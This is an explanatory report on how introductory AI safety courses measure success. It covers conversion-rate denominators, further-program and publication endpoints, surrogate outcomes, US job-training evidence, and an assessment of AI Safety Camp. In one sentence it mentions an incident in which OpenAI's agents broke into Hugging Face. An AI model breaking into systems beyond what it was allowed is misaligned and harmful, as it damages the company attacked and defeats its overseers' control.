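# What counts as success for an introductory AI safety course

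## Courses, funnels and the parts of a conversion rate

An introductory AI safety course is a short course, reading group or bootcamp that teaches the basics of AI safety to people who mostly do not work on it yet. Organizations run these courses to bring people into the field, and they usually judge a course by its conversion rate, the share of participants who go on to do what the organization counts as success. One organization counts applications to a more advanced program, another counts paid jobs, and a third includes posts in government, so two courses with the same 30% conversion rate can have led to very different outcomes.

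AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend or people misuse it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, estimates that a few dozen people worked on such risks full time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Some do technical research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how models work internally, and designing safeguards. Others work on policy, which can mean advising officials, lobbying, or writing an AI company's internal rules. The field also needs operations staff, who handle contracts, hiring and events, and "fieldbuilders", who recruit and train everyone else and run the introductory courses. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, adds grantmakers and founders of organizations to the list.

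### What a course looks like

BlueDot Impact teaches online and claims more than 10,000 alumni. Most newcomers begin with a general course on where AI is heading and then specialize. One of the specialized courses, *Technical AI Safety*, is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, a participant reads and writes for two to three hours, then joins a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight other participants. The course covers the main technical approaches, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad).

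University groups ask less of participants. At MAIA, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about ten people and two facilitators meet weekly for eight weeks over dinner, with no work between meetings. The syllabus, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), starts with trends in AI progress, then covers the ways training can go wrong, and ends with policy. Purdue University (2026) announced a similar seminar in *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course*. It involves half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week, or about 12 hours in all.

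ML4Good (2026) runs bootcamps that house and feed about 20 people for eight days of full-time teaching, on either a technical or a governance and strategy track. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course. A bootcamp can therefore be a later step for a BlueDot alumnus but the starting point in ML4Good's statistics. If that person later finds a job, both organizations can count it.

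### The talent funnel

Fieldbuilders describe the route from first contact to sustained work as a talent funnel, or a pipeline, with fewer people at each stage. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a forum post by a participant in a fieldbuilding residency, divides it into four stages:

- People discover the subject, through videos, books, friends or a university group.
- They start to care enough to consider working on it, often after meeting others who do.
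- They build skills, in mentored research or policy programs.
- They choose a job.

Introductory courses can belong to more than one stage. The overview puts university groups and their introductory fellowships in the discovery stage, but also recommends BlueDot to people in the skill-building stage who don't yet have a chance of getting into a competitive fellowship. The author says the placement of organizations is approximate and doubts that a pipeline is a good way to think about people.

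These are the programs that alumni of introductory courses most often aim for:

- SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs people with a mentor for a three-month research project. It is remote and takes 5 to 20 hours a week, and many participants have never done research before.
- ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches machine-learning engineering to about 30 people in London over four to five weeks. Applicants must already code well.
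- MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, with a mentor and a stipend of $6,400 a month.
- Policy fellowships, such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prepare people for work in government and think tanks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy.

After these come jobs at AI companies, research nonprofits, government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, or organizations that alumni found themselves.

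People take these steps in different orders and skip some. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* describes a common route in which people take an introductory course, apply to the paid fellowships in case one accepts them, and then apply to less competitive unpaid programs such as SPAR. Many people get stuck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the pipeline overview describes people who move from one fellowship to the next because they cannot get hired.

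### Five choices behind one number

A conversion rate is the number of people who reach an endpoint within a stated period, divided by the number who could have reached it. Anyone who computes one has to choose which outcome to count, whom to put in the denominator, how long to wait, what evidence to accept, and whether to subtract people who had already reached the endpoint when the course began.

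BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is a good example because it gives enough figures to calculate the conversion rate in more than one way. The course received 450 applications and made 342 offers. In 2024, staff judged that 123 alumni were working roughly full time on AI safety.

The outcome "roughly full-time work on AI safety" is fairly demanding, though it leaves open what counts as AI safety. BlueDot's current website advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, which is a looser outcome. Comparing the two requires knowing which roles count as "impactful", and the website does not define the term beside the figure.

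The conversion rate depends on the denominator. Dividing 123 by the 342 offers gives 36% (BlueDot prints 37%), and dividing by all 450 applications gives 27%. The rate among people who finished the course would be higher than either, but nobody can compute it because BlueDot did not reliably track attendance in 2022. BlueDot now does, and *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended session 8 and 50% completed a project. Suppose that 20 out of 100 participants in such a course later found safety jobs, and that all 20 had attended session 8 and completed a project. The organizers could truthfully report a rate of 20% of participants, 30% of those who attended session 8, or 40% of those who completed a project.

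Some reports give no denominator. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) write in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles. That may be an excellent result, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many members the group had.

BlueDot followed up after about two years. A longer wait gives people time to finish a degree or survive a few rejections, so rates tend to climb. Generation, a job-training charity outside the AI field, reports in *Our impact* that 71% of its graduates have jobs at three months and 77% at six. A longer wait also gives other influences more time to affect the outcome. The rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts everyone who *ever* reached the endpoint or only those still there on the day of the check. BlueDot's count of 123 includes only people who were working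 on AI safety when staff checked.

Evaluators mostly rely on surveys, public profiles and staff judgment, and BlueDot combined all three. Surveys can cover motives and daily work, but alumni with good news are probably more likely to respond. Evaluators can look up the LinkedIn profiles of people who ignore surveys, though a profile may show little beyond a job title. Staff can weigh both sources, but they have a stake in the result.

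How an evaluator counts missing people can matter more than the source of the data. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports a headline rate of 98% employed or in further study. The college had verified outcomes for 192 of 294 graduates, 66 through a survey and 126 through LinkedIn and other sources. If the 98% covers only those 192, it amounts to about 188 people, or 64% of the class. The true figure could then be anywhere from 64% to 99%, depending on what the other 102 are doing. BlueDot's 2022 evaluation instead divided by all 342 people with offers, so it counted alumni it had no information about as failures.

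BlueDot estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety when it accepted them. Subtracting this baseline leaves 105 people, or 31% of offers. Arguably, those 18 could not have converted and should be removed from the denominator too, which gives 105 out of 324, or 32%. Neither percentage shows how many of the 105 would have entered the field without the course, which is harder to determine.

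The same alumni, with the same jobs, therefore yield a conversion rate of 27%, 31%, 32% or 36%. All four figures are correct, and they differ only because they use different denominators and baselines. The outcome, the waiting time and the evidence are the same for each.

### One participant under four endpoints

Programs and their evaluators mostly choose among four kinds of endpoint. The further-program endpoint counts people who apply to or join a more advanced program after the course. The research endpoint counts people who publish research on AI safety. The job endpoint counts people who are paid to work on AI safety. The adjacent-work endpoint also counts people who do related work outside AI safety research and dedicated AI safety organizations, such as general AI policy, security or operations.

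A hypothetical participant, Marta, finishes an eight-week course and applies to a research fellowship, which turns her down. She writes a blog post about how governments could test AI models. Ten months after the course, she joins the digital team of a government ministry, where she helps choose the software it buys, some of which is AI.

| Endpoint | Under a narrow rule | Under a broad rule |
|---|---|---|
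| Further program | No: she did not join one | Yes: she applied to one |
| Research | No: she has no paper or preprint | Yes: she published something on AI safety |
| Paid AI safety job | No: her employer is not an AI safety organization | Perhaps: it depends on how much of her work concerns the safety of AI |
| Adjacent work | Perhaps: a rule that requires AI policy might exclude buying software | Yes: she works on government technology |

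Marta counts as a failure under the first three narrow rules and a success under three of the four broad ones. The other choices can also change the result. A check at six months would miss her ministry job. A search of public profiles would find her listed as a "digital services officer", with no mention of AI, while a survey would record her reasons for taking the job if she answered it. If she already worked at the ministry before the course, subtracting the baseline would remove her from the job and adjacent-work counts, but her application and blog post would still count.

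### Who uses these rates

Course staff need numbers quickly, since they may start the next round within months. Jones tracked the share of submitted projects that reviewers rated highly and the project completion rate, which rose from 36% in the March 2024 round to 50% in June. Staff can act on these measures straight away, though neither is a career outcome. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* used two other early markers, praise from facilitators and near-perfect attendance, to check whether the application process picked strong participants. BlueDot called both "highly lossy proxies for impact" and knew of high-impact participants whom both markers had missed.

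Funders can assess what their money bought by tracing where a course's alumni went, or by asking people in the field how they got there. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, took the second approach in a survey of several hundred people. 80,000 Hours reports that over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. This is useful evidence that fieldbuilding in general matters to people who enter the field. It cannot be used to calculate a conversion rate for any course, because the survey leaves out everyone who took one and went elsewhere.

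Programs use these rates to advertise to applicants. MATS states in its call for applications that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, and BlueDot uses its 25% figure similarly on its home page. These rates describe the people each program selected, many of whom may have had better prospects to begin with than a given applicant. She would naturally read such a rate as her own chance of success, and so may overestimate it.

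Field strategists, who ask where the field is short of people and which programs it should expand, use the same figures because they lack better ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites figures of around 80% for the share of research fellows who stay in the field, from MATS and from a compilation covering several programs. The paper treats the compilation with caution and suggests that short or remote programs probably do worse. That seems right, and introductory courses call for even more caution because they take people at a much earlier stage.

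### Disagreement that better data would not settle

People who agreed on every detail of Marta's history could still disagree about whether her course had succeeded, because they want different things from it. One aim is more *contributors*, meaning people who do useful work on AI safety. Another is better *contributions*, such as more hours, better research or new organizations. The third is *coordination*, meaning how well all this work fits together, so that two teams do not unknowingly duplicate each other's work and officials know whom to ask.

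A conversion rate measures how many people a course converts, so it covers almost only the first aim. Consider an engineer who already works on AI safety, takes a course, and moves from a weak project to an important one. Her contribution may have doubled, but she adds nothing to a rate that subtracts the baseline. Marta, by contrast, may never do any safety research, but a ministry that employs someone who understands the subject may find it easier to use other people's research. Someone who cares about coordination could value her more than an additional junior researcher.

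How much this matters depends on how unequal people's contributions are. 80,000 Hours calls talent "heavy-tailed", meaning that the best performers produce far more than their peers, and according to the pipeline overview, it is unclear how much a middling technical researcher adds at all. If they are right, a course that produces three outstanding researchers may do more good than one that produces thirty average ones, though its headcount would be a tenth as high. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives another reason not to rely on headcount alone. Research fellowships will graduate an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and the field is short of senior researchers to mentor them. The case for using headcount is mostly practical, because staff can count jobs within a year or two, while the quality of a career takes far longer to judge and is easier to dispute.

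All three aims also make sense only if the field's work does good. 80,000 Hours, which recommends fieldbuilding as a career, acknowledges that some critics think AI safety has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Those critics would see a high conversion rate as a bad result.

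## Applying to or joining a further program

Course staff can observe outcomes involving further programs sooner than papers or jobs. There are four separate outcomes: a participant may intend to apply to a program, apply, win a place, or complete it. A course can do very well on one of these and badly on the next.

### Four outcomes under one name

How soon course staff can measure each outcome depends on the further program's schedule. SPAR, for example, closed applications for its spring 2026 round on January 14 and ran projects from February 16 to May 16. Staff of an introductory course that ended in mid-December could have asked students on the last day whether they intended to apply, then counted applications after one month, places after two and completed projects after five.

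| Outcome | When staff could know it | What it takes from the participant | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to apply | Mid-December | An answer on a survey | Her wish to please the staff |
| Applies | Mid-January | A few hours to a few days of work | Publicity, news about AI, the length of the form |
| Wins a place | Mid-February | A stronger application than most rivals | The number of places and of rivals |
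| Completes the program | Mid-May | Three months of part-time work | Her mentor and her other commitments |

Participants' stated intentions to apply to a further program are weak evidence of success, because stating an intention takes no effort and a participant who has just spent eight weeks with an enthusiastic facilitator may find it awkward to say no. Staff can still use the answers to decide whom to remind about deadlines.

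An application shows some effort, but the amount varies a great deal. One applicant's log, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The applicant recommends taking care over the MATS form because other fellowships ask similar questions and most of the answers can be reused. A person's first application may therefore take serious effort and her fourth almost none. Counting applications would record four successes for her, so it makes more sense to count people who applied at least once.

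Programs also encourage people to apply when their chances are low. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal estimates its own research fellowship's acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% and argues that such figures put people off too easily. That may be good advice for applicants, who risk some hours for a chance at a new career. For an evaluator, it means the number of applicants can rise without their being any more ready.

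Getting a place is much harder than applying. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that, of 2,203 applicants to the summer 2026 round, 1,991 passed an initial screen by a language model, 804 reached the stage where they applied to particular mentors, 519 were invited to a work test or interview, and 126 (5.7%) got offers. If 20 alumni of a course apply and each has that average chance, they will get about one offer on average, with about a 31% chance of none and a 10% chance of three or more. Two equally good courses could therefore easily differ by three offers.

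Completing a program is better evidence than getting a place in one, because the participant has kept up the work for months. Some SPAR participants presumably drop out, and a count of places would include them. But counting completions means waiting longer for results. By May, the staff in the example may have run another course or two without knowing how the December group turned out.

### The case for this endpoint

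*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a study of US job training, gives two reasons why agencies rely on early outcomes, and both apply to AI safety courses. Managers who have to make decisions this year have little use for feedback that arrives years later, and counting outcomes from administrative records is far cheaper than estimating what a program caused.

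Frequent outcomes also make it easier to compare versions of a course. In a hypothetical course, 30 out of 100 participants apply to a further program and 5 eventually take safety jobs. Staff then make a change that raises both numbers by half. The rise from 30 applicants to 45 is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 5 jobs to 7 or 8 could easily be, so staff with only the job figures might drop a good change.

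Applications to further programs and offers from them are also easy to verify, because the program has a dated record of each and could share it if the participant agrees. Staff need a list of the programs that count, but they don't have to judge from a job title whether somebody works on AI safety.

A short course can plausibly affect whether people apply. Staff can tell participants which programs exist, read their drafts and remind them of deadlines. They have less influence over who gets in. When scoring applicants to its largest track, empirical research, MATS gave research skills half the weight, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%, and it discounted research experience that had little to do with the applicant's chosen topics. A 30-hour course can't improve someone's research record much, so a high admission rate may depend more on whom the course recruited than on what it taught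 them.

### How the number of places moves the rate

The number of a course's alumni who get into a further program depends on how many people apply and how many places there are, even if the course and its alumni stay the same. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports that the program received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. If there were 500 places and each application came from a different person, the average applicant would have about an 8% chance, and a course with 40 average alumni in the pool would see about 3 get in. With 2,400 applicants for the same 500 places, about 8 would get in. With 6,000 applicants for 200 places, roughly the number SPAR planned for fall 2025, about 1 would get in.

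The assumption may be wrong, because SPAR lets people apply to several projects and Kairos does not say whether the 6,000 are people or project applications. If they are project applications, each person's chance is higher. In fall 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five. Projects drew between 5 and 249 applications each. Course staff could probably raise their alumni's admission rate just by telling them to apply to more projects, including less popular ones. That would help the alumni, but the course would be no better at teaching AI safety.

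Kairos adds that many of the new applications are weaker and that the number of good ones has grown more slowly. A strong candidate's chances have therefore probably fallen less than you would expect from the total number of applications.

The surge also distorts applications as a measure of a course's success. Many of the new applicants told Kairos that they had become interested because of recent events, such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a course ran both before and after those events, more of its alumni would probably have applied to further programs the second time, even if the teaching had got worse.

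The field's total capacity matters for the same reason. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to graduate in 2026. A single SPAR round of 500 would equal a fifth to a quarter of that total, so one organization's decision to expand can raise the rate at which graduates of many introductory courses are admitted to further programs. Żurek drew on posts and documents from about the past three years and on conversations with people who work in the field. She acknowledges that she had been around AI safety for four months and that much of her material came from a few prolific sources, including MATS.

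Places are also unevenly distributed across subjects. Żurek's best guess is that governance and policy fellowships produce only some hundreds of graduates a year. In the MATS round, 107 of the 1,683 people who selected the empirical track received offers (6.4%), compared with 17 of the 445 who selected policy and strategy (3.8%), though applicants could select more than one track. Alumni of a policy course could easily be admitted to MATS at a lower rate than alumni of an equally good technical course.

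Żurek doubts that selection reliably picks the best people. Reviewers who face thousands of applications have little time for each, similar programs look for different things, and even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance. She also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A course that prepares one more acceptable applicant for a program with spare places adds a fellow to the field, whereas if the program fills every place, the course's graduate takes a place that another applicant would have had.

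### What fellows do next

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, which he thought could lead directly to a job. About a third came from MATS. He found that 139 people (21.5%) had taken at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done so beforehand and 72 (11.1% of the full sample) afterwards, with some in both groups.

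Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows took another fellowship, since none of the nine programs is designed to be much more senior than most of the others. A commenter disagreed and compared fellowships to funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. Each could be right about some fellows. The profiles show that someone took a second fellowship, but not whether that person needed more training or couldn't find a job.

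A fellowship is usually a step forward for someone who has just finished an introductory course, but taking another one may be a sign that a person is stuck. After MATS, 6.9% of alumni took another fellowship, compared with 20.2% after ERA, which is also a research fellowship. A natural explanation is that MATS alumni have less need for another fellowship. If a further program counted as success here, ERA would score about three times as high as MATS, even though MATS is one of the most prestigious programs in the field.

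The alumni of the nine fellowships in Clay's table add up to 665, which is 18 more than the 647 in the dataset, presumably because some people appear under two programs. Similar double counting would occur if every program counted entry to the next one as its own success. A woman who went from BlueDot to SPAR to MATS would produce two successes before anyone had employed her to work on AI safety. Each program would be reporting accurately, but a funder who added up their successes would think that two people had advanced. In principle, a group of programs could all report excellent success rates by admitting one another's alumni.

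Clay's data has other limits. It includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he suspects that fellows often leave out less competitive programs. Some were still in their fellowship and had not had time to take another. Because he started with people who had already won a fellowship place, his figures can't show what share of introductory-course alumni win one.

Clay's data also produced the estimate that around 80% of fellows stay in AI safety, which Żurek treats with caution. If accurate, it would encourage anyone who counts joining a further program as success. Clay extracted the data quickly with AI tools, judged each case himself, and asked readers to treat the result as directional. When a commenter asked how he had defined "working in AI safety", he answered that he "didn't have a formal definition and was eyeballing it a bit". MATS has a similar figure of its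 own, which makes the result more believable for MATS than for the other eight.

### When an early outcome can stand in for a later one

Most people who count applying to or joining a further program as success do so because they expect useful work to follow. They are using it as a surrogate outcome, which is easy to measure early and stands in for a later outcome that matters more. Medical researchers do the same in cancer trials. A trial may need years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers look for an earlier sign that the drug works.

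Even a strong correlation between joining a further program and later getting a safety job doesn't show that joining is a good enough measure of a course's success. Talented and committed people are more likely to do both, and a course could help more people into further programs without making any of them more talented or committed.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for assessing surrogates, explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice's central condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. For a course, with joining a further program as the surrogate and a safety job as the true outcome, it amounts to:

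P(job | joined or not, took the course or not) = P(job | joined or not)

Once an evaluator knows whether someone joined a further program, also knowing whether she took the course should not change the estimate of her job prospects. This can fail even when joining a program is strongly correlated with getting a job. Suppose two hundred similar people apply to a course, and a lottery gives places to half of them.

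| | 100 people without the course | 100 people with the course |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a further program | 20 | 40 |
| Joiners who later got a safety job | 10 of 20 (50%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Others who later got a safety job | 4 of 80 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Total with a safety job | 14 | 14 |

The course doubled the number of people who joined further programs by teaching them to write good applications. But the 20 extra joiners still had the same 5% chance of a safety job as they would have had without the course, so only 1 of them found one. In both groups, joiners were far more likely than others to get safety jobs, yet the course added no jobs. Prentice's condition fails because joiners had a 50% chance of a job without the course and a 28% chance with it. The example makes the pessimistic assumption that the further programs did nothing for the extra joiners, but a correlation alone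 can't rule that out.

The surrogate can also miss real benefits. If a course introduced a participant to an employer who hired her straight away, she would count as a failure because she never joined a further program. Kairos reports that more people are making risky moves, such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety directly, so cases like hers may be getting more common.

A treatment can even improve the surrogate and make the true outcome worse, although the two generally go together. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* calls this the "surrogate paradox". A course might cause it by persuading someone about to get an influential policy job to spend two years on technical fellowships that don't suit her.

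Few surrogates could fully meet Prentice's condition, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the condition may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates in general. A more practical approach is to check across many trials whether the treatments with larger effects on the early outcome also have larger effects on the later one. For AI safety courses, this means that a course's effect on whether participants join further programs has to predict its effect on their later work.

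### Evidence from US job training

No AI safety course seems to have published such a test, but economists have done something close to it for job training. In 1982, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) introduced outcome-based performance standards to public training programs in the United States (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011). More than 600 local centers trained disadvantaged people and could earn extra funding if their trainees did well soon after the program. The standards covered employment and hourly wages when trainees left, and employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. Like a conversion rate, these measures recorded what happened to participants but not what would have happened to them without the program.

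A randomized experiment at 16 centers in the late 1980s allowed researchers to check the measures. Accepted applicants either received access to the program or were excluded from it for 18 months. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as education, recent employment and training center. For each subgroup, they compared the average short-run result with the program's effect on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. If the short-run measures were a good guide to the program's effect, the subgroups with the best short-run results should also have gained the most.

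Heckman and colleagues conclude that the short-run measures had essentially no correlation with long-run effects. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at the end of the program was associated with a $578 smaller effect on 18-month earnings, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. No short-run measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in effects between subgroups, and for the measure that explained the most, the relationship was also negative. Employment measures did somewhat better for men, with three weakly significant positive results, but for women the relationship was negative in seven of eight cases. Measuring at 13 weeks instead of on departure usually made the predictions worse.

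They also reviewed six other studies, of which four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. In the most favorable one, on a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, better short-run employment and earnings measures did go with larger gains in earnings. Those trainees were fairly similar to one another, and they all learned the skills for one occupation in high demand. Introductory AI safety courses are more like JTPA, because they take students, engineers and civil servants who go on to do many different things.

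The further-program endpoint has an advantage over JTPA's employment measures, though, so the JTPA results can't be carried over directly. One reason short-run measures can fail is that good training encourages people to get more training, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. A JTPA trainee who enrolled in college after the program would have looked like a failure on the employment measures, but she would count as a success under the further-program endpoint. The JTPA results do show that sensible-looking targets can guide a national program while giving its managers almost no information about where it does the most good.

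Short-run targets also give staff a reason to choose people who will help the program meet them over people who would gain more from it in the long run. Economists call this cream skimming. A course that wants many alumni in MATS could admit machine-learning students who already have a paper and were about to apply anyway. The share of its alumni in MATS would rise even if the course did nothing for these students.

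In JTPA, this mattered less than critics feared. Heckman and colleagues estimated gains at different points of the earnings distribution, assuming that a trainee would have had the same earnings rank with or without the program. Among women, the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months because they earned nothing either way. From there up to the 90th percentile, the gain was fairly steady at around $800, with larger gains at the very top. Selecting women with better prospects from the upper four-fifths would therefore have had little effect on the total benefit. The results for men were similar but less certain. The data was noisy throughout, and caseworkers probably could not predict who would gain most.

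For AI safety courses, this suggests that selecting people with good prospects inflates the conversion rate but does not necessarily waste places. Places are wasted if those people gain less from the course than others would, but nobody has measured this. Barnow and Smith, who reviewed performance management in job training, note that checking whether a program serves people with poor prospects is relatively straightforward, since it only requires data on who takes part. A course could at least show whom it selects by publishing how many participants had applied to a fellowship, taken another course or done research before they started.

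The JTPA study covered only people whom centers had already accepted, and at one center just a third of applicants reached the lottery. It also could not detect whether the targets made staff work harder for everyone. If they did, that would be a good reason to keep them.

### Follow-up that would validate the endpoint

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, reports that both courses and fellowships have far more applicants than places. An oversubscribed course could identify the applicants it considers suitable, admit some of them by lottery, and track everyone in the lottery. It would record who applied to a further program, who won a place and who completed it. Two or three years later, it would check who was doing AI safety work, using a definition written in advance. Staff would have to track people who never joined a further program as carefully as those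 who did, because Prentice's condition depends on comparing the two groups.

One course would rarely have enough people to test its effect on joining a further program or on later jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who join a further program, a trial needs nearly 700 people in each group. Effects on jobs are probably smaller, so detecting them would require even more people. Several courses would have to use the same definitions and pool their results. The most important comparison would then be whether the courses with the largest effects on joining also had the largest effects on later work. If they did, staff of similar courses could reasonably use joining as an early sign of success. They would need to repeat the check when the further programs changed, since a program that grows from 200 places to 500 may not lead to the same careers.

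A smaller study could test whether the further programs themselves change people's careers. In its summer 2026 round, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waitlist. Comparing applicants who narrowly got an offer with those who narrowly missed one would show roughly how much a place changes the careers of similar applicants, if MATS recorded who later came off the waitlist. Sixty-three people are too few for a precise answer, but MATS could combine several rounds.

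Just tracking alumni would be even cheaper. If those who joined further programs did no better than those who didn't, staff would have good reason to drop the endpoint, but if they did better, that would not be enough to validate it. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database in which programs share information about participants with their consent, and hopes that people will use it to build a system for tracking the impact of fieldbuilding. Having one record per person would make double counting much easier to spot. But people who leave the field may have little reason to keep their records current, and an evaluator needs to know about them too.

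Evaluators may hardly need a surrogate for some participants. Kairos used to estimate that the most promising people in its programs took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates about five to nine months. If that is right, evaluators could check those people's actual work almost as soon as a further program would have ended. But the estimate covers a select group, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR participants, and most people who take an introductory course will take longer.

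## Publishing research

Publishing research is a step closer to what the field wants from newcomers than joining a further program, because it shows that someone has already done useful research, not just that she may do some later. But evaluators disagree about what counts as a publication, and a stricter definition can cut the reported publication rate by more than half.

### What counts as a publication

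Evaluators might count only peer-reviewed papers or anything a participant has put online, depending on how strict they are. The choice matters because newcomers publish a lot of informal work. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 68% of the 72 respondents had published, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Publication | Who checks it first | Usual wait once the author has finished |
|---|---|---|
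| Forum post | Nobody | None |
| Code | Nobody | None |
| Preprint (a paper that the author puts online before peer review) | A moderator, who checks little beyond topic and format | A few days |
| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, who usually set a fairly low bar | One to two months |
| Conference paper | Several reviewers, who reject most papers at leading conferences | About four months |

One project can take several of these forms. A participant may post early results on a forum in March, put a preprint online in May and have the paper accepted at a conference in September. An evaluator who counts publications instead of people could count her three times.

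Evaluators also have to decide whether work from the course itself counts. If everyone who completed a project in BlueDot's June 2024 course had posted it on a forum, and forum posts counted, the course would have had a 50% publication rate on its last day, before anyone had done any research outside it. Excluding course work avoids this, but some participants continue their projects after the course, and excluding those projects could leave out the best research they do.

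There also needs to be a rule for which research topics count. Someone who learns machine learning on a safety course and then publishes a paper on faster image recognition has published AI research, but the paper does nothing for safety.

### Evidence that needs no survey reply

Anyone can look up a publication, so an evaluator doesn't depend on alumni to answer a survey. Arb Research, a consultancy, surveyed everyone who had attended AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers work on research projects in small teams. Only 24 people replied, about 10%. When Arb looked up participants' careers and publications itself, it covered 101 people.

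Publications also have dates, so an evaluator can check years later what each person had published before the course. This gives a baseline that doesn't rely on memory, and someone who doubts the result can repeat the search.

The search will miss some people because many LessWrong users write under pseudonyms, some researchers have very common names, and some change their names. An evaluator who finds nothing under a participant's name will probably record that she published nothing, so the count is likely to be somewhat low, especially if it includes forum posts.

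### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb argued in its January 2024 assessment that a program lasting a few weeks probably can't change how hard or how well someone works in the long run, so the camp's largest contribution is likely to be new researchers. Arb therefore tried to estimate the share of participants who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. The assessment presents one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. Arb said that the lead author, Sam Holton, had investigated independently, though it invited its directors and the organizers to comment before publication.

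The 101 people Arb looked up had attended the fourth, fifth or sixth camp. Arb chose these camps because all three ran online and had ended long enough ago for later research to appear. It found that 67 of them (66.3%) had written something about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts, and 48 had a publication. Arb gives the second share as 48.5%, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%, so the correct count may be 49.

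Arb then looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. Only 21 people (20.8%) qualified. The other 27 with a publication had presumably published before the camp or had only published work connected to their camp project.

Some of the 21 had research experience in AI or a related field, so they might well have started publishing anyway. Arb removed them and was left with 8 people (7.9%) who had "plausibly changed their career trajectory towards AIS" (AI safety). One of the 8 was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, a safety research organization.

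The survey gave Arb another way to estimate the rate. Of the 24 respondents, 4 (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them but that they were already heading that way. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer surveys, so Arb also calculated the rate assuming the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply, which gives 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

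These rates lead to very different costs. The organizers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. The last column below is calculated from Arb's counts and the $300,000 budget.

| Who counts as a success | Count | Rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has written anything on AI or AI safety | 67 of 101 | 66.3% | $4,500 |
| Has a publication | 48 of 101 | 47.5% | $6,300 |
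| First published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | $14,400 |
| Said the camp was pivotal, among respondents | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | $18,000 |
| First published after the camp, with no earlier research experience in the area | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | $38,000 |
| Said the camp was pivotal, among all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | $187,000 |

The first two figures greatly underestimate the cost of producing a researcher, because they credit the camp with people who had published before it began. The $187,000 is probably too high, since the camp probably converted at least one of the 225 people who didn't reply. Counting just one more person would also change it substantially. Elsewhere in the assessment, Arb refers to 5 respondents who called the camp pivotal, one more than this figure counts, and including that person would lower the cost to about $149,000.

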